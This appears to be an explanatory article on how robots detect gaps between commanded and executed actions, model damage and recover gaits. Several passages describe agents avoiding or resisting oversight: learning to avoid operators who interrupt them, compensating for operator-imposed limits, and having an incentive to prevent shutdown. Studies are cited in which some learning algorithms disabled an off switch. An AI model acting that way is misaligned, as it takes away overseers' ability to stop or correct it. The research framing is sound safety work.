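# Should agents model their own malfunctions as part of the world?

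## Commanded and executed actions

Robots act by sending commands to motors, and software agents by sending commands to other programs, but these commands do not always have the intended effect. Engineers in fault-tolerant control study how a machine can detect these failures and compensate for them. AI safety researchers study how people can keep the power to stop or redirect an autonomous machine. The two problems overlap because a person who intervenes also causes a difference between what the machine commanded and what happened.

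A four-legged robot is walking across a field. Its controller commands a torque (a turning force) of 10 newton-metres at one knee, but the leg moves as if the torque were only 4. The motor may be worn and produce less torque for the same command. The leg may be stuck in deep mud, which resists the motor and leaves only 4 newton-metres to move the leg. Or an operator may have limited the joint to 4 newton-metres after seeing a person come close.

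The *commanded action* is what the agent's controller or policy tells its body or tools to do, here 10 newton-metres. The *executed action* is what the body or tools actually do, and here the leg moves as if the motor had delivered 4 newton-metres. "The gap" means the difference between the two. The figure of 4 is an estimate. In mud the motor may well deliver its full 10, so a torque sensor at the joint would give different readings for mud and wear. Robots without such a sensor can estimate torque from the motor's current, but friction in the gears distorts that estimate, as *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) points out.

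A worn motor causes a *malfunction*, or fault, which is a gap that comes from a defect in the agent's own body, software or decision-making. Mud, wind or an accidental knock can cause a *disturbance*, which is a gap that comes from the surroundings. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a list from the International Federation of Automatic Control that goes back to a 1997 article, uses "malfunction" only for an intermittent irregularity and "fault" for any unpermitted deviation from the standard condition. The everyday sense of "malfunction", which includes a permanently worn motor, suits the present subject better. The list defines a disturbance as "An unknown (and uncontrolled) input acting on a system", which covers both mud and a limit that an operator sets without telling the robot.

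The operator is an *overseer*, a person or system with the authority to stop, redirect or change the agent. Limiting the knee is an *override*, in which the overseer replaces the commanded action with another at the moment of execution. A *correction* is any act by which an overseer changes what the agent does or aims at, including overrides, shutdown and retraining. The usual grounds for correction are errors in a system's beliefs, objective or behaviour (Carey and Everitt, 2023). Some systems receive a signal when an override happens. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drone navigation, every executed action carries a label, which is zero if the action came from the drone's own policy and a different number for each supervisor. The robot in the field has no such label and can observe only that its leg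 moved too little.

*Compensation* is a change in commands that restores the intended result despite the gap. How a robot can compensate depends on the form of the gap, and roboticists model a weak motor in two ways. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) multiplies the command by the joint's health, a number between 0 and 1, which for the knee would be 0.4. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) uses an efficiency factor in the same way. On this model, the robot can get the intended 10 newton-metres by commanding 25, provided the motor can take such a command. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) instead lowers the maximum torque the motor can produce. If the maximum is 4 newton-metres, a command of 3 still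 produces 3, but a command of 25 produces only 4, and only the other joints can make up the loss. An operator's limit also sets a maximum, so on this second model the same equation, with the same number, can describe both wear and an operator's override.

*Disturbance Estimation of Legged Robots* (2025) reports an experiment on a real robot that comes close to the example. The researchers halved the output torque of the right hind knee on a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, and had the robot step in place with and without a disturbance observer, a program that estimates unexplained forces so that the controller can counter them. With the observer, the height and tilt of the robot's trunk stayed close to their targets, and closer than without it. That is a good result for fault tolerance, but the researchers imposed the "fault" on purpose, just as an operator does when limiting a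 joint. An observer of this kind works from forces and motion, which don't show why a person weakened the knee.

### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, has a standard way to write down such a situation, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state $s$, which for the walking robot includes its joint angles, its speed and the ground under it. It takes an action $a$. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ comes next, and the reward $R(s, a)$ is a number that scores the step, for instance by the distance covered. A discount $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which it chooses, written as the probability of each action in each state. The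 aim is a policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With a discount of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

Under the Markov assumption, the probability of what comes next depends only on the present state and action. A robot's worn knee makes this assumption harder to satisfy. The wear affects every later step, so it belongs in the state, but the robot cannot observe it directly and must infer it from past commands and their results.

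Inaccurate transition probabilities can lead a robot to choose the worse action. Suppose a long stride earns a reward of 2 if it succeeds and −5 if the robot falls, while a short stride always earns 1. With a sound knee, the long stride succeeds 95% of the time, and its expected reward is $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 5 = 1.65$. If a weakened knee lowers the success rate to 60%, the expected reward drops to $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.8$. A robot that still plans with the old probabilities will keep choosing the long stride, even though the short one is now better, and will fall on 40% of its attempts.

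*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning, places anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside the agent. A robot's motors and linkages and a person's muscles therefore usually count as part of the environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, and the agent may know much about what lies beyond it. Where the boundary falls can also depend on the purpose. A driver's actions might be choices of destination, pressure on the pedals or twitches of the leg, and Sutton and Barto leave as an exercise whether any of these is the right level. For the knee, the missing 6 newton-metres are a fact about how the world responds if the action is the command, but a fact about which action occurred if the action is the torque that moves the leg.

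A *world model* predicts what will follow from an agent's action. In the usual form, given in the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), the model takes the current state or observation and an action, and predicts the next state or several future ones. Such definitions tend not to distinguish the action the agent commands from the action its body executes. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), for instance, defines an action as a command that the agent issues, then says in the next sentence that the next state depends on the "executed action", and uses one symbol for both. Using one symbol causes no problems as long as the body carries out each command as issued.

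An agent's *self-model* is the part of its predictions that concerns its own body or behaviour. Not every robot that adapts to damage has one. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) divides the field into methods in which the robot builds and maintains a representation of its own dynamics, and methods in which it finds an effective policy without first modelling itself. A self-model can go out of date, a difficulty that *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) attributes to the robot's inability to observe its own body from the outside, as it observes everything else.

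There is a more general reason to doubt a clean line between agent and world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, contrasts a player who acts on a video game from outside, through a controller, with an agent that is part of the world it acts on and made of the same kind of stuff. The embedded agent cannot ignore its own workings as the player can, because its parts, including the knee and the computer that controls it, can change like any other object.

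### Three places to record the gap

Suppose that the command affects the world only by way of what the body does. The transition probability then splits into a factor for the body and a factor for everything else:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{e} B(e \mid s, a)\, W(s' \mid s, e)$$

Here $e$ is the executed action, $B$ is the probability that command $a$ produces $e$, and $W$ is the probability that the world then moves to state $s'$. In *Time to Take Embodiment Seriously*, Martin (2022) locates the body in two parts of the standard formalism: the transition dynamics, which depend on its mass and materials, and the interface, which determines what the agent can sense and do. The formalism does not require a separate $B$, so a designer who wants one has to add it. There are two other ways to store what happened at the knee.

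The agent can record the fault **in a model of the body** by changing $B$, so that a command of 10 newton-metres at this knee now produces 4, and leaving $W$ alone. What it has learned about the effect of 4 newton-metres on grass or gravel stays valid, and it can plan any later task around a weak knee. But this relies on a correct diagnosis. If the cause was mud, the robot will keep putting less load on a healthy leg even on dry ground. If the cause was the operator, it will shift the load to its other legs and may return to the pace the operator meant to prevent.

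If the malfunction is modelled in the **transition probabilities**, the agent keeps "commanded 10" as its action and learns that, in this situation, the command leads to a short step. It will then tend to avoid situations in which its commands achieve little. That is sensible with mud, which a robot can learn about through its joints. The robot in *Adaptive Locomotion on Mud through Proprioceptive Sensing of Substrate Properties* (2025) uses joint signals to estimate how strongly mud resists a limb going in and coming out. Avoidance is less welcome when the agent learns to avoid an operator. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, which gives a reward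 of 0. The average reward for trying to fetch a box is therefore 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside, though nobody wanted it to change its preference.

**In the agent's own policy.** The agent records 4 newton-metres in its memory as if it had chosen that action. Orseau and Armstrong propose treating interruptions this way. The overseer temporarily imposes a different policy, and the learning algorithm processes the data as if the agent had decided to follow it. Under some learning rules, such as Q-learning, which rates an action by the best that could follow it, this leaves the agent's estimate of what 10 newton-metres would achieve unchanged. It will therefore command 10 again next time, and it gains no reason to avoid the operator or spare the knee. Similarly, *BEE* (2026), a method for training robots while a person stands ready to step in, records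 the person's correction as the executed action in the same memory as the robot's own attempts, although it also keeps copies of the corrected stretches in a second memory.

An agent that ignores its malfunctions plans badly, as the stride calculation shows, so there is good reason to build robots that detect every gap between commanded and executed actions and correct for it. Much of robot control does this without identifying the cause. *A Three-Level Whole-Body Disturbance Rejection Control Framework for Dynamic Motions* (2025) compensates for faults, modelling errors and outside forces in a single optimisation. *CARO* (2026) feeds the unexplained part of each joint's behaviour directly into the walking policy, which reduces the need to identify the disturbance precisely. Compensating before finding the cause seems right for a machine that may be about to fall over. But a rule to restore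 the intended result, whatever stands in the way, would also apply to interventions by an overseer.

At the level of a single joint the damage is limited, since the worst such a controller can do is push harder or lean on another leg. An agent that plans further ahead has more options. If it receives a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent shutdown reduces its return by 10. In the MDP, it is therefore better off preventing the shutdown by any means that lowers its return by less than 10. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that almost any goal gives an agent this incentive by default, though it only becomes a practical problem once the agent is capable enough to consider actions like disabling the shutdown code. They call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction and does not try to prevent or manipulate it. *The 2026 Singapore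 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a similar property, interruptibility, which means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

A corrigible agent should still act on some gaps between commanded and executed actions. Soares and colleagues also want the agent to repair its safety measures when they break, or at least report the breakage. If the operator sets the limit at 4 and the knee delivers 10, that is also a malfunction, and the robot should care about it.

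The agent should presumably plan around the missing 6 newton-metres if wear or mud caused the loss and disregard it if the operator did, but it then needs some way to tell these causes apart. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the MDP to cases where the executed action may differ from the policy's choice, and train four learning algorithms in two small simulated worlds. The algorithms that left an off switch alone also failed to avoid impairing themselves, and those that avoided the impairment disabled the switch. Langlois and Everitt found that an algorithm could get both right only if the designer chose which interventions to record as changed actions and which to record as part of the world's response.

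## Robots that infer a model of their own body

A robot cannot tell from one short step whether wear, mud or an operator's limit caused it, but it can make more movements and search for a model of its body that would explain all the results together. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, built a four-legged robot that did this. It started with no description of how its parts fitted together, inferred a self-model from its own movements, and used that model to plan a gait. When it lost part of a leg, it revised the model and found another gait.

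### Tests on which the models disagree

The Cornell robot had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two tilt sensors. A command was a set of desired joint angles. The joint sensors served only to check that the motors had reached those angles, so what the self-models had to explain was the tilt of the main body during each movement. The procedure ran in a cycle:

1. The robot performed a movement, at first an arbitrary one, and recorded the tilt.
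2. A search program produced 15 candidate self-models to match the readings so far. Each was a simulation of a body with its eight limbs arranged in some flat pattern of chains or branches.
3. A further search tried out movements on all 15 models and picked the one on which their predictions differed most.
4. The robot performed that movement, and the program returned to step 2 with one more result to explain.

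After 16 cycles, the robot took the most accurate model, used it to search for a gait that covered a good distance, and then tried to walk. By then it had made 16 physical movements and about 250,000 simulated ones.

Step 3 is the clever part. A model that survives step 2 already accounts for the earlier movements, so repeating them would not separate it from its rivals. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, explain that disagreement among successful models points to whatever the data have left open. Suppose two candidates remain, one with a whole left hind leg and one with the lower half missing. If the robot lifts that leg, both models predict a level body and the result teaches it nothing. If it puts weight on the leg, one model predicts a tilt of 0 degrees and the other 15, and the sensor reading will count against at least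 one of them. With variance as the measure of disagreement, the next movement is

$$a_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_i(a) - \bar{y}(a)\right)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_i(a)$ is the tilt that model $i$ predicts for movement $a$, $\bar{y}(a)$ is the average prediction and $n$ is the number of models. With the two models above, lifting the leg scores 0 and leaning on it scores 56.25.

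The Cornell researchers tested whether the choice of movements mattered by comparing their procedure with two simpler ones that used the same number of physical movements and about as much computation. They ran each procedure 30 times on the intact robot and 30 times after the damage.

| Procedure | Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | Mean model error, intact robot | Mean error in the damaged leg's length |
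|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random movements, then modelling | 7 of 30 | 9.62 cm | 5.60 cm |
| A random movement in each cycle | 8 of 30 | 9.70 cm | 4.55 cm |
| The movement of greatest disagreement in each cycle | 13 of 30 | 7.31 cm | 2.17 cm |

The difference between 13 and 8 successes in 30 runs could be luck. The better evidence that choosing the tests helped is the differences in mean error, which are large compared with the spread between runs. Even the best procedure got the arrangement of limbs wrong in 17 of 30 runs, and a robot in the field has no true body plan to check its model against. It can, however, measure how much its candidate models disagree. Over the 30 runs, this disagreement correlated only moderately with the actual error (0.425), and the researchers used it to choose a model for walking. They searched for a gait in that model 30 times and tried all 30 results on the real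 robot. The gaits carried the robot forward, unlike random behaviours, but the distances differed from the predictions, most likely because of friction and of balanced postures from which the robot could tip either way.

The robot lost the lower part of one leg. It restarted the cycle from its best model, found that the leg was shorter, and planned a new gait that let it keep moving forward. The average error was 2.17 cm, more than a fifth of the shortened leg's actual length of 9.7 cm, but the model was apparently accurate enough for the robot to limp.

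### What the model has room for

After the damage, the program kept the arrangement of limbs it had already inferred and could change only the limbs' sizes. This makes the search faster, and it gives the right kind of answer when a leg has lost its end. But it also means that the program had to explain any tilt the old model failed to predict by changing $B$, the model of the body, and not $W$, the model of the world. If the floor had sloped, or if someone had held up a corner of the robot, the best available model would still have been a body with limbs of different sizes, and the robot would have planned its gait for that body.

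A longer list of possible changes helps. *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change* (Bongard and Lipson, 2004), an earlier study done entirely in simulation, describes a program that allowed for six: a part breaks off, a part gains mass, a motor weakens, a joint jams, a sensor fails, or the floor tilts by up to 30 degrees. The program could combine up to four of these to explain the readings of a second simulated robot, which stood in for a physical one. It compared only the first 20 of 1,000 time steps, because two robots with almost the same damage soon move quite differently.

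The study covered 13 situations, with ten runs for each and four trials of the "physical" robot in each run. In one typical run, an angle sensor had failed by 50%. After one trial, the program estimated the failure at 78% and added a jammed joint that did not exist. After two trials, it identified the fault exactly. It could also distinguish a sloping floor from damage to the body using the robot's ordinary sensors. In three situations outside the program's list, one of them a loss of mass, the recovery was not statistically significant. The list also did not include intervention by a person.

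This method would also have difficulty with an operator who intervenes only some of the time. When Bongard and Lipson described its general form in 2005, they assumed that the target system was consistent, and so gave every past test equal weight. That assumption holds for a broken leg, which stays broken from one test to the next, but not for a knee that an operator limits only while someone is nearby. No single body could explain the results, and the method counts as having failed when no model fits all the data. That failure might be a useful alarm, but only if the robot then stops instead of accepting the model that fits best.

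### Comparing commanded angles with visible ones

The Cornell robot's self-models described the shape of its body and assumed that its motors followed commands. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) wanted to distinguish a motor that had stopped following commands from a body that had changed shape. They placed five depth cameras around a tabletop robot arm and recorded it in 7,888 random poses over about 17 hours. They used these data to train a neural network that takes four joint angles and a point in space and returns the distance from that point to the robot's surface. The distance is zero on the surface, so one can reconstruct the whole body in any pose by querying many points. For the real arm, the model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace.

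The diagnosis starts from prediction error. The robot compares the body in view with the body its model predicts for the commanded angles, and a jump in the error reveals that something has changed. To find out what, the robot uses the model in reverse:

$$\hat{q} = \arg\min_{q}\; d\left(\text{observed body},\ \text{predicted body}(q)\right)$$

Here $q$ is a set of joint angles and $d$ measures the mismatch between two shapes. A random search finds the angles $\hat{q}$ that best reproduce the body the cameras see. These angles are an estimate of the executed action, which the robot can compare with the commanded angles. If one joint's estimated angle keeps differing from the commanded one, its motor is not carrying out the commands. If all the angles match but the predicted shape still differs from what the cameras see, the body itself has changed.

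For the first kind of change, the researchers unplugged the data cable of one motor, which left its joint at 90 degrees. The inferred angle was near 90 degrees whatever the command. For the second kind, they attached a 3D-printed stick to the end of the arm, and the inferred angles matched the commands. Each diagnosis needed one three-dimensional view of the arm. Updating the model then took 50 new views and about eight minutes of further training.

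The test was small, with one arm and one example of each kind of change, and Chen and colleagues left the case where both changes happen together to later work. Still, of the methods considered so far, this one comes closest to measuring the gap directly. It does not show the reason for the gap. The paper gives "the second joint motor is broken" as an example of a diagnosis, but in the experiment a person had unplugged a working motor.

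The approach also relies on clear images. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, tested a more recent visual self-model by Hu, Lin and Lipson, which learns from the robot's outline against a white background. Blur, speckles and electronic noise in the images raised the error in the predicted body to three to five times its normal level. In front of leaves, pigeons or an ordinary laboratory, the area shared by the extracted outline and the true one was only 15% to 25% of the total area they covered. A network trained to pick out the robot raised this to around 70%, and filters suited to each type of noise brought the prediction error nearly back to normal. Without such measures, a robot could presumably mistake a dirty lens for a damaged arm, since both sharply raise the prediction error.

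### Diagnosis from motion and force

A robot in a field has no ring of cameras around it to record how its body moves. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025) used a single cheap motion sensor on the body of a six-legged robot. When the robot is undamaged, its sideways and forward tilt vary by less than 5 degrees within any half-second of walking. If the variation stays above 5 degrees for two seconds, the program reports damage and starts working out which parts are missing. It uses a recording of the damaged robot attempting its normal gait, rather than special test movements, which might damage the robot further.

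The self-model is a list of 18 digits, one for each of the three links in each leg, where 1 means the link is present and 0 means it is absent. Losing a link also removes every link below it, so each leg has four possible states and the robot has $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible bodies. A genetic algorithm runs for 20 generations of ten candidates, keeping the better half each time and varying the rest. It simulates five seconds of walking for each candidate and compares the simulated turning and tilting with the recording, after a filter removes noise and aligns the timing.

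The program identified the damaged legs in 16 of 18 tests and took about nine and a half minutes on average. It was right in all 14 tests with two damaged legs but in only two of the four tests with one. In those four, it sometimes also reported damage in a healthy leg that moves in step with the damaged one. It often miscounted the missing links within a leg. On a slope covered with sand and rocks, which the simulation did not include, it still identified the two damaged legs, so it does not always model unfamiliar ground as damage.

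The researchers created the damage by locking links at fixed angles rather than removing them. The program recorded the locked links as absent, since a link in this model is either there or not. Farghdani and colleagues mention the locking as a source of error, because a locked leg still has its weight. But an operator might also lock a leg to restrain a robot. Recording that leg as absent may hardly matter for planning the next step, though it would matter to an operator who later unlocks the leg and finds that the robot has stopped using it.

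Soft robots allow much faster adaptation, at some cost to the diagnosis. The wrist in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* contains six plastic cylinders with a lattice structure, and it senses force from the way they deform. A cut or burn changes that relation. The researchers listed 54 places where a cylinder could suffer damage and trained a network to compress any combination of these into three numbers. From the compressed states they picked 30 representative ones, $z_1$ to $z_{30}$, before any new damage occurred. A second network $f$ predicts the force $y$ for each of them from the measured deformation $p$, and the adapted prediction is a weighted sum:

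$$y(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{30} a_i\, f(p, z_i)$$

After damage, only the weights $a_i$ need to change, and ordinary least squares finds them almost at once. Adapting a single cylinder took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection, and reduced the sensing error by 87% on average. The full wrist needed 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computation. In a test where the wrist guided a robot arm along a curved surface by touch, it kept contact for 85% of the path both before the damage and after adapting to one burnt and one cut cylinder. Without adaptation, it lost contact before the end. However, the wrist needs a known weight or an external force sensor while it adapts.

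The weights describe how a cylinder now behaves, but they don't show which strut is broken or distinguish damage from repair. When the researchers glued cut cylinders back together, the stiffness differed from the original by about 9%, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The method fits new weights after a repair just as it does after a burn. This is sensible for a force sensor, which has to be accurate no matter who changed it, but it also means that the model doesn't record whether a person acted on purpose.

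### Recognising one's own body

All these methods assume that the robot already has the right body in view or under its sensors. If other people or robots are in the picture, a visual self-model could learn the wrong body. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, tested a humanoid with 29 joints on this problem, filming it with a fixed camera. The robot sensed its own posture (proprioception) through readings of its joints and heading. It had no description of its appearance and no labelled images. A standard image program cut out the two bodies in each frame, and the robot had to select its own.

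The training uses the fact that posture changes over time. When the robot raises its left arm, one of the two outlines in that frame has a raised left arm, while outlines from other moments mostly do not. One network turns the joint readings of frame $i$ into a list of numbers $f_i$, and another does the same for the outlines. The two outlines in a frame are then blended into $g_i$, with most of the weight on the one that better matches the readings. Training minimises

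$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot g_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(f_i \cdot g_j / \tau)}$$

over batches of $N = 32$ frames, where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from poor ones. The loss falls when readings match the picture from the same moment better than pictures from other moments. A bystander's posture does not follow the robot's joints, so giving weight to the bystander's outline makes the match worse, and the network gradually learns to favour the robot's.

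After training on real recordings of a person beside the robot (25,667 frames in total), the system chose correctly in 99.69% of held-out frames. This result might reflect appearance, since a person looks different from a robot, so the researchers separately trained and tested the system on simulated scenes with two identical humanoids. It reached 99.50% there. Four general-purpose vision-language models given the same scenes and joint angles scored between 43% and 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

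The researchers then trained a three-dimensional self-model on the selected outlines. To test how much correct recognition mattered, they swapped some of the outlines. The predicted body overlapped with the true one by 90% when all the outlines were correct, and by the same amount when the robot had chosen them itself. The overlap fell to 77% with one outline in five swapped, and to 11% with half of them swapped. As the errors increased, the model began to show extra body where the bystander stood. With the accurate model, the robot brought its hand close enough to a lamp in 44 of 50 attempts, and reached the lamp through a hole in a board in 10 of 14.

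Chen and colleagues define the self operationally as the visible body whose changes agree with the robot's internal state. This is a reasonable test of which body belongs to the robot, but it does not use the robot's commands. If an operator moves the arm by hand, the joint readings and the image change together, and the robot will correctly recognise the arm as its own even though it never commanded the movement. Psychologists would distinguish the sense of owning a body from the sense of causing its movements, and this system has a counterpart only to the first.

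### What an overseer can inspect

An overseer can inspect an explicit self-model. A list of links shows which leg the robot treats as missing, and the arm's model can draw the body it currently represents in about 2.4 seconds. An operator who locked leg 3 and then sees it listed as missing can correct the entry, provided they check it before the robot plans around it. A controller that simply pushes harder has no such entry to correct. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* proposes that every change a deployed humanoid makes to itself should pass a safety check under human oversight before it takes effect, and finds that current safeguards largely overlook changes to the body model.

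A robot's self-model may look right and still be inaccurate. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two models of a simulated seven-joint arm that differed only in the position and direction of the joint axes. Their images matched the real views about equally well, but one model misplaced the hand by 34.19 mm on average and the other by 2.49 mm. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model had the better image score. The more accurate model took its axes from hand movements measured one joint at a time. An overseer who wants to rely on a self-model should therefore ask for physical measurements as well as convincing images.

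However, a robot cannot learn why a person intervened by measuring its own body. Even a perfect estimate of the walking robot's weak knee is equally consistent with wear and with a limit set by an operator, so the information that an operator set the limit has to come from outside the self-model.

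## Robots that compensate for damage without a full self-model

A damaged robot can often keep moving without finding out what broke. It needs a way of moving that still works, and a robot with many joints usually has several ways that make little use of the broken part. A six-legged robot with a broken leg can hold that leg in the air, walk on its "knees", or crawl.

### Searching for a gait that still works

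Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, gave a six-legged robot a simulation of its intact body and left that simulation unchanged after the damage. The simulation is then wrong about gaits that depend on the broken part and still roughly right about the rest, and the program learns to tell these two groups apart:

1. A search program keeps 100 candidate gaits and improves them in the simulation.
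2. After every 40 rounds of improvement, the robot performs one candidate, picked at random, for three seconds. A camera on its back measures how far it moved.
3. The program compares this distance with the simulated one and learns to predict the difference from the pattern in which the simulated feet touch the ground.
4. The search goes on, now favouring gaits that travel far in the simulation and should travel about as far in reality. It also favours variety, so that the candidates do not all become alike.

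If the simulation predicts 60 cm and the robot covers 10 cm, the program becomes less likely to choose gaits with similar footfalls. After 25 tests, the robot also tries the fastest gait that the program expects to transfer well, and it keeps whichever tested gait went furthest. The whole process takes about 20 minutes, and the robot moves for about six of them.

Koos and colleagues cut the power to one leg, shortened another by half, and removed one or two legs. A standard gait that covered 78 cm in three seconds on the intact robot covered at most 26 cm after any of this damage, while the typical gaits from T-Resilience covered between 30 and 65 cm. T-Resilience did worst after the loss of a hind leg. About half the test gaits tipped the robot over, the program discarded those tests, and with only five runs the result was not statistically better than that of a simple local search. The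 researchers also ran their own version of the Cornell self-modelling method, which found no working gait in any condition. It sometimes inferred the robot's body incorrectly, and some gaits that worked in simulation made the real robot fall.

In several runs, the local search found gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance travelled. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because an exaggerated distance also differs from the simulated one. The outdated self-model was therefore still useful for checking the robot's measure of its own success.

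In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues did most of the searching before any damage occurred. Their robot also had six legs, and 36 numbers defined each gait. The researchers sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, in steps of a quarter, and had a program look for the fastest gait of each type. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, the resulting map held around 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

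When the robot's performance drops, it tries the most promising gait in the map, measures its speed, and corrects the predictions for similar gaits. After a single test, the corrected prediction for gait $x$ is very nearly

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + k(x, x_1)\,\bigl(y_1 - m(x_1)\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the speed in the map, $x_1$ is the tested gait, $y_1$ is its measured speed, and $k$ runs from 1 for identical gaits towards 0 for very different ones. With several tests, a statistical model called a Gaussian process combines the corrections, and it also gives an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for each prediction. The next gait to test is the one with the highest $\mu(x) + 0.05\,\sigma(x)$, so the robot leans slightly towards gaits it knows less about.

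Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for the first gait and the damaged robot manages 0.05. With Cully and colleagues' settings, a neighbouring gait, in which one leg spends a quarter more of the time on the ground, has $k \approx 0.75$, so its prediction falls from 0.28 to about 0.09. A gait that always keeps one leg in the air, when the first gait always kept that leg on the ground, has $k \approx 0.06$, so its prediction only falls from 0.25 to 0.23. One bad test can therefore rule out many similar gaits while very different ones remain candidates.

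The robot stops searching when its best measured speed reaches 90% of the highest speed that the corrected map still predicts, so the target falls as the robot lowers its estimate of what it can still do. For example, if the one-leg-up gait reaches 0.22 and no prediction exceeds 0.24, the robot settles for that gait, even if it used to walk at 0.32.

The robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds to find a new gait when one leg was shortened, unpowered or missing, or when two legs were missing. The paper's headline figure is "less than two minutes", but the slowest 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds. The new gaits typically reached 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard gait with the same damage. Across 240 runs, including some with an intact robot and some with a makeshift repair, only 2 reached the limit of 20 trials. A robot arm with eight joints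 also learned to drop a ball into a bin despite faults such as a stuck joint or a joint with a permanent 45-degree error, usually in under 30 seconds.

This works well partly because the robot needs so little information about the cause. The same procedure also found faster gaits for an undamaged robot on slopes. But the only trigger is a drop in performance, by an amount the user sets. Cully and colleagues leave the effects of triggering the procedure too early to later research. An operator who slows the robot by limiting a joint would presumably trigger it, and the robot would then search for the fastest gait the limit still allows.

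### Learning while the task goes on

A robot arm can return to its starting position after each trial, but a walking robot in a collapsed building may end its first trial facing a wall. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, therefore had a damaged robot learn while it travelled to a series of targets. Simulations of the intact robot first produce a repertoire of several hundred actions, each with a predicted outcome. A Gaussian process then learns how the outcomes on the damaged robot differ from these predictions. If an action should move the robot 20 cm straight ahead but moves it 12 cm and turns it left, the Gaussian process predicts a similar result for that action and others like it.

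A planning program simulates many sequences of these corrected actions, accounting for the uncertainty of each, and picks the one most likely to reach the target without a collision. The robot performs only the first action, for about three seconds, then updates the corrections and plans again. In tests with a missing leg, a shortened leg or a faulty motor, a real six-legged robot recovered most of its ability to get around, without human help.

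In Markov decision process terms, the robot learns what follows from a command without separating the body's part, $B$, from the world's, $W$. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues assume that the robot already knows where the obstacles are. The robot would record the effect of anything else that changes its movement, including soft ground or a hand on its back, as a change in the action's outcome.

Short trials can also mislead, because a gait may do well for a second and then deteriorate, as Kim (2026) observes in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*. Before deployment, Kim's program runs candidate gaits on simulated damaged robots for twelve short segments and a final three seconds, and learns to predict how each gait holds up. After damage, the robot tries a gait for 0.75 seconds and continues for another 0.75 seconds if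 the gait looks viable. It then walks for 0.75 seconds with the best gait so far before trying another.

Kim's selection rule ranks gaits by a low estimate, $\mu - 0.5\,\sigma$ on the first trial and $\mu - 0.35\,\sigma$ afterwards, so uncertainty counts against a gait. In the rule used by Cully and colleagues, uncertainty counts in a gait's favour. Kim's caution makes sense when a robot that falls has to start its next trial from where it fell. Over 108 simulated tasks with a severed leg, a severed lower leg or locked joints, Kim's method scored 0.106 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1 than a baseline modelled on the work of Cully and colleagues, and it ended with a very poor gait 27.8 percentage points less often. Its scores after severed legs and lower legs were still low. Its final gaits were better than those of a robot that kept its old gait, but average quality over the whole recovery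 was not clearly better. Kim's predictions also use a description of the damage that the baseline lacks, so the comparison does not test caution alone, although separate tests during development suggested that caution was the clearest source of the gains.

### One summary for the body and the ground

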